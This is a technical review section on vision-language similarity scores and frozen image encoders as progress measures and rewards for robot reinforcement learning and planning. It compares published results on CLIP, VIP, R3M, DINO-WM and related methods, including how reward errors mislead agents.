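In a successful expert recording, the task advances more or less steadily from the first frame to the last, so progress correlates highly with time, as does anything else that changes steadily. The frame number, for example, has a correlation of exactly 1, although it contains no information about the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that such recordings cannot show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time.

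A frozen image encoder doesn't receive the frame number, but it can pick up things that change as the recording goes on, such as the arm moving steadily across the picture or the daylight fading. Reward-Zero's penalty, which favours any visible change, would tend to raise the score on an expert recording even if the goal sentence described a different task.

Goal images give an encoder a further advantage if they come from the recording being scored. When the last frame is the goal, it matches itself perfectly, and the frames just before it match almost as well because they look nearly the same. Even an encoder that captures nothing useful about the task would then put the end of the recording in roughly the right order. Using a goal image from another attempt avoids this.

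One check is to score the same recording against a different goal. For 150 successful recordings, Chen and colleagues report that "True" had an average log-probability of −1.68 (a typical probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with instructions from other tasks. TOPReward's output therefore depends on the goal as well as on how much video the model has seen. The same check would work for a similarity score. If "an open microwave" gives much the same rising curve as "a shut drawer" on a recording of a drawer, the rise depends little on either goal.

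As another check, Chen and colleagues took 150 successful and 129 failed attempts and measured how often a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this happened 73% of the time when they scored each attempt by GVL's value-order correlation, and 94% of the time when they used a separate success score built from TOPReward's probabilities. The frame number would get 50%, because it correlates perfectly with time in every recording, so successes and failures would score the same.

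### When progress reverses

The bias works in the other direction when a robot makes a mistake, such as dropping a cup it has to put on a shelf, because a score that correctly reflects the setback is penalized.

| Frame | Event | True progress | Rank by progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup on the table | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Gripper lifts the cup | 0.4 | 3 |
| 3 | Cup close to the shelf | 0.7 | 4 |
| 4 | Cup back on the table after a fall | 0.1 | 2 |
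| 5 | Cup on the shelf | 1 | 5 |

The squared differences between time and rank add up to 6, so a score that matched true progress exactly would have a value-order correlation of only 0.7, while a score equal to the frame number would have a correlation of 1.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, replace time with a reference measure of progress that can fall. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames showing errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The reference rises steadily through each stage, falls during an error no faster than it had been rising, then rises again. If progress was rising by 0.1 percentage points a frame and had reached 20%, an error lasting 60 frames would bring it down to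 14%. This rule sets the size of the drop, so a real error might undo more or less of the task than the reference shows.

Wang and colleagues' results show that the choice of test recordings can hide a difference between two methods. They trained a model that predicts a probability for each level of progress, and tried turning the probabilities into one number by taking either the median or the peak nearest to the previous estimate. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the average errors were almost equal, at 1.09 and 1.10 percentage points. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained a mistake, the average error was 6.0 points with the median and 3.3 with the nearest peak. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

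Every ReSTEP recording ends in success, and the marked errors cover only about 3% of the stage-labelled frames in the bottle task, so even in that task an average over all frames mostly reflects normal progress. Wang and colleagues tested only models trained on these tasks, not similarity scores from frozen encoders.

Liang and colleagues' survey tests setbacks more broadly, using a set of robot attempts in which over half lose progress at some point. Whenever true progress changed from one second to the next, they checked whether each evaluator's output moved in the right direction, and they counted an unchanged output as a miss. The published figures imply that about a tenth of these changes were decreases.

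| Evaluator | Rises detected | Falls detected | Share of signalled falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| GVL, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 42% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given a sequence of frames | 60% | 24% | 74% |

TOPReward with the same Qwen model had a value-order correlation of 0.942 on the successful recordings of ManiRewardBench. In this test, the falls in its values were little better than random guesses, since about 10% of randomly chosen changes would have been falls anyway. The two results come from different recordings, and Liang and colleagues had to interpolate TOPReward's curve to get one value per second, which may have hidden short changes. Even so, the high correlation did not indicate the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newest models in the test, also missed most setbacks.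 In one recording, a robot knocks over the shelf it has been putting books on, and the scores from only five of the nine plotted evaluators fell.

None of the 27 evaluators is a plain similarity score from a frozen encoder. Such a score has the advantage of depending only on the current frame, so it cannot count progress that the robot has undone. If the dropped cup lands where it started and the arm returns to its first position, the score returns to its first value.

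This does not help when a mistake looks like success. Liang and colleagues found that general-purpose vision-language models detected lost progress far more often after the robot dropped an object than after it put one in the wrong place. A wrong placement involves the same grasp, movement and release as a right one and differs only in the destination. CLIP was poor at distinguishing positions in the controlled tests, so its image-sentence similarity scores would probably miss many of these errors too.

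## Reinforcement learning with text-goal similarity as the reward

An agent that learns from a similarity reward can find failures that score highly but don't appear in recordings. In experiments since 2023, some agents learned difficult poses from a single sentence, while others failed at tasks that an agent can solve by chance.

### Poses for a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid eight poses. Its only reward was the cosine similarity between the current image and a one-sentence goal, computed with the largest public CLIP model. They trained each agent for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps and used the first sentence they tried for each pose.

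| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

One author watched 100 episodes for each pose and estimated how long the humanoid held it. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure might be biased and published videos so that others could check. Side splits are easy to recognise, so the bias probably matters more for a pose like hands on hips, where the rater had to decide whether the hands were on the hips or the chest.

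The 100 episodes for each pose all come from one trained agent. Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four random seeds, saved a copy of the agent every 128,000 steps, and evaluated the copy with the highest CLIP reward. The success rates therefore don't show how many of the four runs learned the pose. But choosing the copy this way required no human labels, so a user could do the same. It also makes the five successes more convincing. For example, if any run had found a wrong pose that scored higher than kneeling, this procedure would have selected that agent instead.

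A similarity reward is well suited to holding a pose in fixed-length episodes, because the agent only has to reach the highest-scoring state and stay there. The humanoid never managed to stand on one leg, but this may be because its round feet make the pose physically impossible, rather than because of a problem with CLIP.

The result depended heavily on how the scene looked. In the simulator's original graphics, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the humanoid and the background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. The physics and the goal sentence stayed the same, so this is good evidence that appearance alone can decide whether a similarity reward works. It also limits the claim that one sentence is enough, because someone had to notice the problem and redesign the scene.

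Rocamonde and colleagues tested the pole-balancing task CartPole more carefully. The standard version ends the episode when the pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward learns to balance the pole because longer episodes earn more reward. They removed this rule, and agents trained with the CLIP reward still balanced the pole in every test for most strengths of goal-baseline regularisation. Agents did equally well in MountainCar with realistic textures.

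### Choosing among alternative goals

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP to decide whether the agent had reached its goal, and did not try to score partial progress. They compare the current image with the goal sentence *l* and with sentences for other goals *l*′, then convert the similarities into a probability:

$$p(l\mid o)=\frac{\exp(s(o,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(s(o,l')/\tau)}$$

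Here *s* is the similarity for image *o*, the sum includes the goal itself, and τ is a temperature. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The comparison corrects for images that match every sentence unusually well or badly. Suppose an agent has to open the calculator on a phone, and the alternatives are the clock and Gmail. The following example uses invented similarities and a temperature of 0.01.

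| Screen | Calculator | Clock | Gmail | Probability of calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator open | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 87% |
| Clock open | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 27% |

Plain similarity to the calculator sentence is higher when the clock is open than when the calculator is. The probability is higher when the calculator is open, and any threshold between 27% and 87% would give the right reward for both screens. However, a sentence that scores high with all images still has an advantage, because the formula doesn't remove per-sentence offsets.

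The probability also depends on the alternatives in the list. If the goal is to lift a mug and all the alternatives are about other objects, the probability may be high as soon as the mug is in view. Adding an alternative such as "a mug on the table" would help, but someone has to think of it. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives at random from the other goals in the same environment and kept them fixed during training.

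Baumli and colleagues tested the method in two environments: a simulated house, where the agent had to find objects, lift them or place them next to other objects, and an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. The agents never received the true reward, but it rose along with the CLIP reward during training, including on goals that the agents had not trained on. The CLIP reward somewhat overestimated the true reward throughout. Within their training budget, they saw no reward hacking, which they would have seen as the true reward falling while the CLIP reward kept rising.

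On the phone, goals that described the finished screen ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked considerably better than instructions ("Open [app]"), probably because captions describe what a picture shows.

These results are stronger evidence that CLIP can detect success than that it can measure progress. The reward is sparse, so the agent must first reach the goal through exploration. Each episode ended as soon as CLIP's probability passed the threshold, so a false positive earned the same reward as a real success. The true reward still kept rising.

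### An arm that never touched the door

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When the task was to open a door, the arm moved its gripper to roughly where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. In a window task, the gripper went to the window but also missed the handle.

According to the paper's text, these agents had only the similarity reward, but according to a caption, they also had the true reward. This makes no difference for the door, because the true reward was 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the agent never succeeded.

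Fu and colleagues attribute such errors to differences between the encoder's training images and the simulator. Their main encoder, LIV, may also have contributed, because it was trained to match each sentence with the last frame of a video clip. In a clip of someone opening a door, the last frame shows both the open door and the person's hand in a new position. A robot arm can move to a similar position without opening the door.

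They then compared agents on ten tasks, with five random seeds each. The agents received the objects' exact positions as input and used images only for the reward, so poor vision in the policy can't explain the failures. Some of the results are below.

| Task | True reward only | Similarity only | True reward plus LIV | True reward plus CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
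| Reach a position | 60% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Open a window | 80% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of ten tasks | 37% | 0% | 28% | 38% |

Agents rewarded only for similarity failed all ten tasks, with or without goal-baseline regularisation. On the drawer-closing task, agents rewarded only for success learned to close the drawer every time, so ordinary exploration must find the solution fairly often. The similarity-only agents learned not to close it, presumably because some other state scored higher.

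The effect of adding similarity to the true reward is less certain. Each average covers 50 training runs, so changing one run from complete failure to complete success raises it by two points. The nine-point loss with LIV is therefore equivalent to four or five runs failing instead of succeeding, and the one-point gain with CLIP is negligible. Fu and colleagues multiplied the similarity by 0.05 before adding it, and found in two tasks that larger weights usually did worse. They added the similarity itself rather than its change from step to step, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply. Their remedy is to train small layers on top of the encoder, using data from the task.

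### Similarity and novelty as extra rewards

Rewarding an agent for observations that are new to it can encourage exploration without any knowledge of the goal. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such a novelty reward as the baseline that a similarity reward should beat.

The experiments used three games. Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of hazards and collects keys. In the Minigrid task, the agent must visit objects in a given order across several rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each agent had a written list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and received a reward based on the similarity between the game's frames and the current instruction. When the accumulated reward for an instruction reached a limit, the program moved on to the next. One version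 of the reward used only the current frame, and another used a stretch of recent frames.

All the agents in the table also received the game's own sparse reward. The scores combine the success rates on the individual instructions, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
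| Similarity, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and similarity, current frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and similarity, recent frames | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the similarity reward than with the novelty reward or no added reward. In Minigrid and Crafter, the similarity reward cancelled most or all of the benefit of novelty when an agent received both.

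The three games don't provide equally good evidence. In Crafter, the list of instructions was itself harmful because it set a fixed route to a diamond and included nothing about what to do when a zombie attacks. The differences in Montezuma are small. The loss is clearest in Minigrid, at least for the version that scores the current frame, but the game's abstract coloured shapes look nothing like photographs.

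Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play, using 80,000 pairs of recordings and instructions for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma. Their results therefore concern adapted encoders, not frozen ones used strictly zero-shot. An untuned CLIP would probably have performed even worse on such graphics, but they do not report a comparison.

Fine-tuning made the encoders accurate on recordings. On test pairs from Crafter, about 98% of the rewards they gave were correct. Results were still poor when an agent was learning, although the harmful instructions were partly responsible. In Montezuma, where 83% to 88% of the rewards on test pairs were correct, agents collected rewards over large areas of the room and even for falling off a cliff, which presumably happens rarely in expert recordings.

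### Reversed, reordered and truncated behaviour

To find out what the encoders missed, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions. They played the frames backwards or changed "do" to "do not" in the instruction. They also joined two recordings and their instructions, then swapped the order in only the recording or only the instruction, or cut away one half. The altered pairs still received high similarity scores, although the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction and the fine-tuning data had included similar altered pairs as hard negatives.

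The scores for reversed and reordered recordings are clear errors. If the instruction is to turn off a machine and then repair it, repairing it first is dangerous. The scores for truncated recordings are harder to judge, because an agent that has picked up a tool but not yet fixed the machine has made progress, and a progress score should reflect that.

Huang and colleagues define a false positive as any reward above zero for behaviour that does not satisfy the instruction, so even a perfect progress score gives false positives until the task is complete. They concede that rewarding partial success can help exploration, provided that the reward doesn't overstate the value of that success. The definition suits their agents because the program moved to the next instruction once the accumulated reward reached a limit, so an agent could collect the full reward for an instruction by repeating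 an easy first part of it.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding wrong behaviour does more damage than failing to reward right behaviour. They tested this with artificial rewards computed from the game's internal state, which removes the encoder as a source of error. One version left out the reward at *x*% of the states that should earn one. The other kept all the correct rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering *x*% of the map. The extra rewards lowered the agent's final score more than the missing ones did.

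However, the two versions don't contain the same amount of error. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 point each, with *x* at 20, the first version removes two rewards, worth 2 points in total, while the second adds 200, worth 20 points in total. The comparison may show only that the larger error does more harm.

A second experiment in Montezuma gives stronger evidence. The agent had to leave through a particular door, which needs a key. All agents given only a novelty reward succeeded. When Huang and colleagues added small rewards for coming near each target state, the success rate fell to 73.3%. When they instead rewarded agents for following the instructions in any order, it fell to 16.7%, because agents kept returning to the door without the key. An agent with no instruction rewards effectively has only false negatives, so in this game having no progress reward was better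 than having a misleading one.

Even correct instruction rewards measure progress along one route, so they can penalise a better one. Agents with these rewards but no novelty reward always succeeded eventually, but learned more slowly than agents with only a novelty reward, which had discovered that they could skip the prescribed ladder by jumping straight to a rope.

### What the theorem assumes

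Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, starting with why intermediate rewards should help. They treat learning with a sparse reward as a random walk through the possible settings of the policy network. The time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance, so a distance of 10 takes about 100 units of time, while five stretches of 2 take about 5 × 4 = 20 in total. This assumes that the instructions divide the path to a good policy into stretches without making it much longer, which the jump to the rope calls into question.

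For false positives, they use a framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan introduced in 2021. It adds to the reward an estimate *h*(*s*) of how much reward the agent can still collect from state *s*. The gap between the agent and the best possible agent then has two parts, one due to imperfect learning and the other, the bias, due to errors in *h*. The bias has a useful upper bound if *h* is pessimistic, which means that in every state

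$$\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big]\Big)\ge h(s)$$

The condition requires that, from each state, at least one action leads to a reward and a next estimate that add up to at least the current estimate. It fails at any state that *h* overestimates if *h* does not also overestimate a state that can follow it. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives weaken the bound but false negatives do not.

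The claim about false negatives is not always true. Suppose a robot needs two steps to shut a drawer, success is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 0.9 at the start and 1 when the drawer is half-shut. The estimate for the start is correct, but the arm blocks the camera when the drawer is half-shut, so the estimate there is 0. From the start, the discounted estimate is 0.9 × 0 = 0 for pushing and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for standing still. Both are below 0.9, so the condition fails although no estimate is too high. An agent that relies mainly on the estimate will stand still, so a missing reward in the middle of a task can keep an agent from finishing, just as a misplaced one can.

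The theorem also assumes that definite states mark the completion of each instruction, and that a wrongly rewarded agent looks closer to the goal than it is. The second assumption is plausible, since the agent still has to go back and carry out the instruction. But the paper's explicit formula for *h* multiplies the true value by a factor between 0 and 1, which rules out overestimates. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a rigorous argument for rewards based on several frames. The result is an upper bound, so a weaker bound does not prove that learning is slower.

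### Rarer rewards

The practical remedy in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* doesn't depend on the theorem. Huang and colleagues replace the continuous score with a one-time reward for each instruction:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge\hat q]-p(l),\;0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the score reaches a threshold *q̂* and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that about 90% of correct pairs pass it. The second term, *p*(*l*), is the share of recent steps at which the score for instruction *l* passed the threshold, so the agent earns little reward for an instruction that seems to be fulfilled all the time.

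For the version that scores the current frame, including the second term raised the result from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid and from 0.142 to 0.162 in Montezuma. In Crafter it lowered the result from 9.4 to 8.0, because the agent has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive and the second term penalises repetition. Using the new reward together with novelty, rather than novelty alone, raised the result from 55.5 to 57.7 in Minigrid and from 0.174 to 0.267 in Montezuma.

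The similarity scores therefore contained useful information, at least in Montezuma, but the agents could use it only after Huang and colleagues discarded most of the scores' detail. Baumli and colleagues also got good results by applying a threshold to the output of their frozen encoders. Both methods use similarity only to detect when a task or subtask is complete, so the agent must learn how to complete it without guidance from the scores.

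### Reward-Zero as an addition to a hand-written reward

In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang and colleagues added CLIP similarity to hand-written rewards that already guide the agent at every step. They trained agents on simulated manipulation and walking tasks with and without the CLIP term, keeping all other settings the same. They report that adding the term made learning faster and more stable and raised success rates, and that some agents solved complex tasks that agents could not learn from the hand-written reward alone.

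This use of similarity differs from the one in Meta-World. The hand-written reward already guides the agent, so the CLIP term can be wrong about part of the task without determining the outcome. The CLIP term's completion bonus is negligible at CLIP's usual similarity levels, so nearly all of the term's effect has to come from its base reward, which can be either the similarity score itself or the change in score from one step to the next. If it is the change, the term is almost pure shaping and can hardly alter the best policy.

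Something other than the goal sentence could explain the gains. The first-frame penalty resembles a novelty reward because it favours any visible change, and Huang and colleagues' results show how much novelty can contribute by itself. Training the same agent with an unrelated goal sentence would distinguish the two explanations.

### One sentence for each stage

Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) returned to similarity as the main source of reward in *RMTL* and tried to make it work for grasping. A simulated arm had to pick up a cube from a random position and hold it above the table. When the text goal was a single sentence describing the final state, the score hardly changed while the gripper was far from the cube, so it gave the agent no guidance on reaching the cube.

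Ateş and colleagues divided a cube-grasping task into approaching the cube, aligning the gripper and grasping, and wrote a sentence for each stage. One sentence describes a gripper pinching a red cube between two fingers. At each step, a frozen CLIP-type encoder compares images from six cameras with the sentence for the current stage, and the reward is the average similarity. The scores often differ between cameras because the gripper hides the cube from some of them. The researchers also changed the scene's appearance by using a bright red cube, a wooden table and a grey background.

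In tests with random starting positions, the complete system succeeded about 98% of the time. A version that chose the stage by a fixed rule reached 94%, a version without the hierarchy reached 89%, and an agent given only a single sentence never succeeded. The single-sentence agents had the same rendering and learning settings, so these settings can't explain the difference.

However, training relied on the simulator's true state, so the result does not show that an encoder can guide grasping without it. During the first phase, a rule based on distances decided which sentence applied. This rule signals when the agent is close to the cube, which is a large part of what a progress measure should do. Training also began with the gripper near the cube and moved on to harder positions only when the agent was succeeding reliably, as measured in the simulator. A useful control would keep the rule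 and the order of starting positions but replace the similarity score with a fixed reward for each stage.

Switching between sentences can also lower the reward when the agent enters a new stage, because sentences have different offsets. If a good approach scores 0.9 and the first moments of alignment score 0.8, the agent could earn more by staying just short of the switch. The high success rates suggest that this was not a serious problem here.

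### Contact, rendering and the true reward

Similarity rewards seem to work for poses and fail when a robot has to touch something. Poses are easier in one respect, because the agent directly controls what the sentence describes, the humanoid's body. In a door task, the sentence describes the door but the agent controls the gripper, which can move far across the image before the door moves.

In the tasks that failed, either success and failure look alike to the encoder or the sentence leaves out what matters. A phrase about reaching a goal position, for example, does not say where the position is. In Meta-World's reaching task, the arm only has to move its gripper to a given position, yet agents with similarity as their only reward scored 0%. The humanoid had trouble with arms crossed and hands on hips, though neither pose requires an object. Baumli and colleagues' agents learned to lift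 objects, and the arm in *RMTL* learned to grasp, so contact alone does not explain the pattern.

The best evidence on rendering comes from the humanoid, where changing only the textures raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%. Ateş and colleagues used the same altered scene for every method, so their comparison doesn't show how much the alterations helped. Realistic rendering was not sufficient in their case, since the single-sentence agents failed with it.

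A true reward that is zero until the first success can't correct a misleading similarity score before then. In Fu and colleagues' tests, agents with only the true reward opened the door half the time, but agents that also received LIV's score never did. The hand-written rewards in *Reward-Zero* give feedback at every step, so they can outweigh a wrong similarity score from the start, but they require the engineering work that a similarity reward was supposed to replace.

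## Planning and learning towards goal images

When the goal is an image, the modality gap does not arise. An agent or planner can search for actions that bring the embedding of its camera image closer to that of the goal image. This works only if the two embeddings get closer as the agent makes progress throughout the task.

### VIP, R3M and CLIP in a simulated kitchen

In 2022, Ma and colleagues compared five frozen encoders as rewards: VIP, R3M, CLIP and the ImageNet networks ResNet50 and MoCo. All five had the same architecture. The robot had 12 tasks in Franka Kitchen, each seen from three cameras, for 36 combinations of task and camera. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration. In the easy setting, the robot started from the 20th frame of the same demonstration, where its gripper was mostly near the object. In the hard setting, it started above the edge of the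 stove.

In the first experiment, a planner tried 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator itself at each step and scored each sequence by the distance between its final image and the goal image. The simulator's outcomes are exact, so prediction errors can't explain any failure. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, more than any other encoder, and only VIP made real progress in the hard setting.

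Giving the planner more sequences to try raised VIP's success rate to 44%, while R3M and ResNet50 often did worse. More search finds images closer to the goal in the embedding space. If success falls at the same time, those closer images must show less progress.

In the second experiment, agents learned by trial and error, with the change in distance as their reward. Agents using VIP reached a success rate of 40%. Agents rewarded only for success solved none of the tasks, even when they received exact positions instead of images. In Fu and colleagues' Meta-World tests, by contrast, agents learned only when they were rewarded solely for success. The results probably differ because random exploration almost never completes a kitchen task, so even an imperfect reward along the way can help a great deal.

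### R3M as an input and as a distance

In the learning experiment, the policy also used each encoder to represent the scene, so VIP might have performed best because it gave the policy better input. Ma and colleagues tested this with imitation learning, where the policy copies demonstrations and needs no reward. They also measured how often the distance to the last frame increased between consecutive frames in real-robot demonstrations. This distance should shrink at almost every step because the robot is completing its task.

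| Encoder | Success at imitation | Steps on which the distance grew |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 55.9% | 32% |
| VIP | 53.6% | 24% |
| MoCo | 45.0% | 38% |
| CLIP | 44.3% | 44% |
| ResNet50 | 41.8% | 37% |

R3M was the best input to a policy, so input quality doesn't explain VIP's lead as a reward. A distance between embeddings includes every part of them, even the irrelevant parts that a policy network can learn to ignore. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how far a drawer is shut (from 0 to 1) and one that varies between 0 and 5 with the arm's position. A policy can learn to use only the first number, but the distance to a goal image depends mostly on the second.

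VIP and R3M used the same footage and training settings, so the difference probably comes from their objectives. Two further comparisons support this. Encoders retrained on the same footage with MoCo and another standard self-supervised method still gave far worse rewards than VIP. An encoder trained with a simplified version of VIP's loss, without the term that pulls the first frame towards the goal, beat all the older encoders in the easy setting but fell far behind VIP in the hard one.

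VIP's distance to the goal is still noisy, since it increased on about a quarter of the steps in successful demonstrations. In 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, VIP's reward correlated highly with a hand-written reward from at least one camera. This is a generous criterion, because a user would have to know in advance which camera to choose.

### Learning from twenty demonstrations

Ma and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from recordings alone. Three of the tasks had 20 demonstrations each, and the drawer task had 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. They compared plain imitation with a version that weights each recorded action by exp(τ*R*), where the reward *R* is the change in the similarity score over that step. With τ = 0.1, the value used for most tasks, an action whose reward is 5 points higher counts 1.65 times as much.

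| Task | VIP, imitation | VIP, weighted | R3M, imitation | R3M, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so one trial changes it by ten points. On the drawer, R3M's reward added 70 points, more than VIP's 50, although the same distance had misled the planner in the kitchen. This difference fits the idea of optimisation pressure, since a method that only reweights recorded actions can't search for new images that score well for the wrong reason. On the last two tasks, R3M policies failed with and without the weights, so it is unclear whether R3M's reward or the use of its embeddings as input caused the failures.

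### How DINO-WM plans

A real robot can't try dozens of action sequences before each movement, so DINO-WM predicts their outcomes with a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examined released DINO-WM models on three simulated tasks. In PointMaze, the agent steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, it must go through a door into the next room. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle.

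The planner uses the same kind of loop as Assran and colleagues' planner. In each of 30 rounds, it scores 300 sequences of 30 actions, then samples the next 300 around the average of the ten best. For each sequence, the predictor computes the embedding five actions ahead, then repeats this step from its own output until the sequence ends. The score is the average squared difference between the last predicted embedding and the goal's grid of patch embeddings, plus a tenth of the same measure for the agent's physical state. The agent executes the first five actions of the final average, then takes a new image and plans again.

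DINO-WM reached the goal in 85.4% of episodes on PointMaze, 72.9% on Wall and 68.8% on Push-T, with 144 episodes per task. When the agent carried out its whole first plan without taking new images, these rates fell to 75.0%, 64.6% and 61.8%.

V-JEPA 2-AC, the system that Assran and colleagues used to control a robot arm, plans in a similar way. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested whether the released model ranked a different robot's recorded actions, taken from the public BridgeData V2 collection, above 100 random alternatives. The model tended to rank the recorded actions higher when the target was the next frame, but its ranking was close to chance when the target was ten frames, or two seconds, ahead. The recordings differ from the model's training data, which may account for some of this weakness.

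### Prediction errors and metric errors

A planner can choose a bad action sequence because the predictor predicts the outcome incorrectly (a prediction error) or because the measured distance from that outcome to the goal is inaccurate (a metric error). The success rate depends on both errors, and also on how much the planner searches and how often it replans.

Zhang and Li therefore executed every sequence in the planner's last round and compared the results with the scores. In a small search of five rounds with 64 sequences each, DINO-WM's final round included at least one successful sequence in 88.9% of PointMaze episodes. The sequence with the best score succeeded in 56.9% of episodes, and a random one in 33.9%. Choosing by score was clearly better than choosing at random, but it often missed a successful sequence that the search had already found.

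After the full search, choosing a candidate by its score no longer worked better than choosing at random. The best-scoring candidate succeeded in 72.9% of the 144 episodes and a random one in 73.6%. A better choice would still have helped, because 80 of the episodes had both successful and failed candidates left.

To separate the two kinds of error, Zhang and Li measured regret, which is how much farther from the goal the chosen sequence ends than the best one available. They divided it by the average regret of a random choice. Suppose the best sequence ends 0.5 units from the goal, the average sequence 2.5 and the chosen one 1.7. The normalised regret is then (1.7 − 0.5)/(2.5 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is no better than chance. They calculated it once with the predicted embeddings and once with embeddings of the images that each sequence actually led to. The second calculation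 removes the prediction error.

| Task (DINO-WM, small search) | Regret with predicted outcomes | Regret with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Push-T | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In PointMaze, almost all the regret came from the predictor. When the real outcomes were used instead of predictions, choosing by distance between DINOv2 embeddings gave nearly the best sequence. In Push-T, even a perfect predictor would have helped little, because the distance itself ranked the outcomes poorly. PointMaze may be easier because only the ball's position matters. Success in Push-T depends on the positions of the pusher and the block and on the block's angle, and a small rotation of the block changes little of the image.

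The same researchers trained two scoring functions to replace the distance, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the distance did, but neither raised the planner's success rate, perhaps because the planner uses the score to generate candidates as well as to choose among them.

### A perfect simulator with a distant target

Alrasheed and colleagues removed both the predictor and the encoder. On 16 Meta-World tasks, their planner looked five steps ahead in the real simulator and scored each outcome by the true straight-line distance of the hand, gripper opening and objects from a target state. The target came from an expert's solution to the same episode and moved ahead as the robot advanced. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

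The learned version, a predictor on top of the frozen video encoder V-JEPA 2.1, succeeded in 76% of episodes when the target was near and 40% when it was far. Using learned features and predictions instead of the simulator lowered the success rate by about 16 points for near targets and barely changed it for far ones.

The drop occurs because physical distance to the goal can increase while the robot is making progress. Suppose a robot has to move a cup from 30 cm right of its hand to 10 cm left of the hand's starting position, and the hand must end there too. At the start, the hand is 10 cm from its target and the cup is 40 cm from it, a combined distance of √(10² + 40²) ≈ 41 cm. When the hand reaches the cup, both are 40 cm away, and the combined distance has risen to 57 cm. A planner that can only plan as far as reaching the cup will leave the hand where it is, or move it left without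 the cup, rather than reach for the cup.

### A planner that never moves

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can get stuck in this way even if its predictions are exact and its search always finds the best-scoring sequence. In their construction, every state lies on a parabola. The state with coordinate *s* is the point (*s*, *s*²), and the goal is (2, 4), where *s* = 2. Each action increases *s* by any amount from 0 to 1/8. The planner looks five actions ahead, so it can raise *s* by at most 5/8. The embedding is the point itself, and the squared distance to the goal is

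$$D(s)=(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2$$

| *s* | −1.5 | −0.875 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.625 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D*(*s*) | 15.3 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

An agent at *s* = −1.5 only has to keep going forwards to reach the goal. But every forward move within its reach ends farther from the goal than it started, so the best-scoring plan is to stand still. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so it never moves. Allowing backward moves doesn't help, because the agent settles at about *s* = −1.71.

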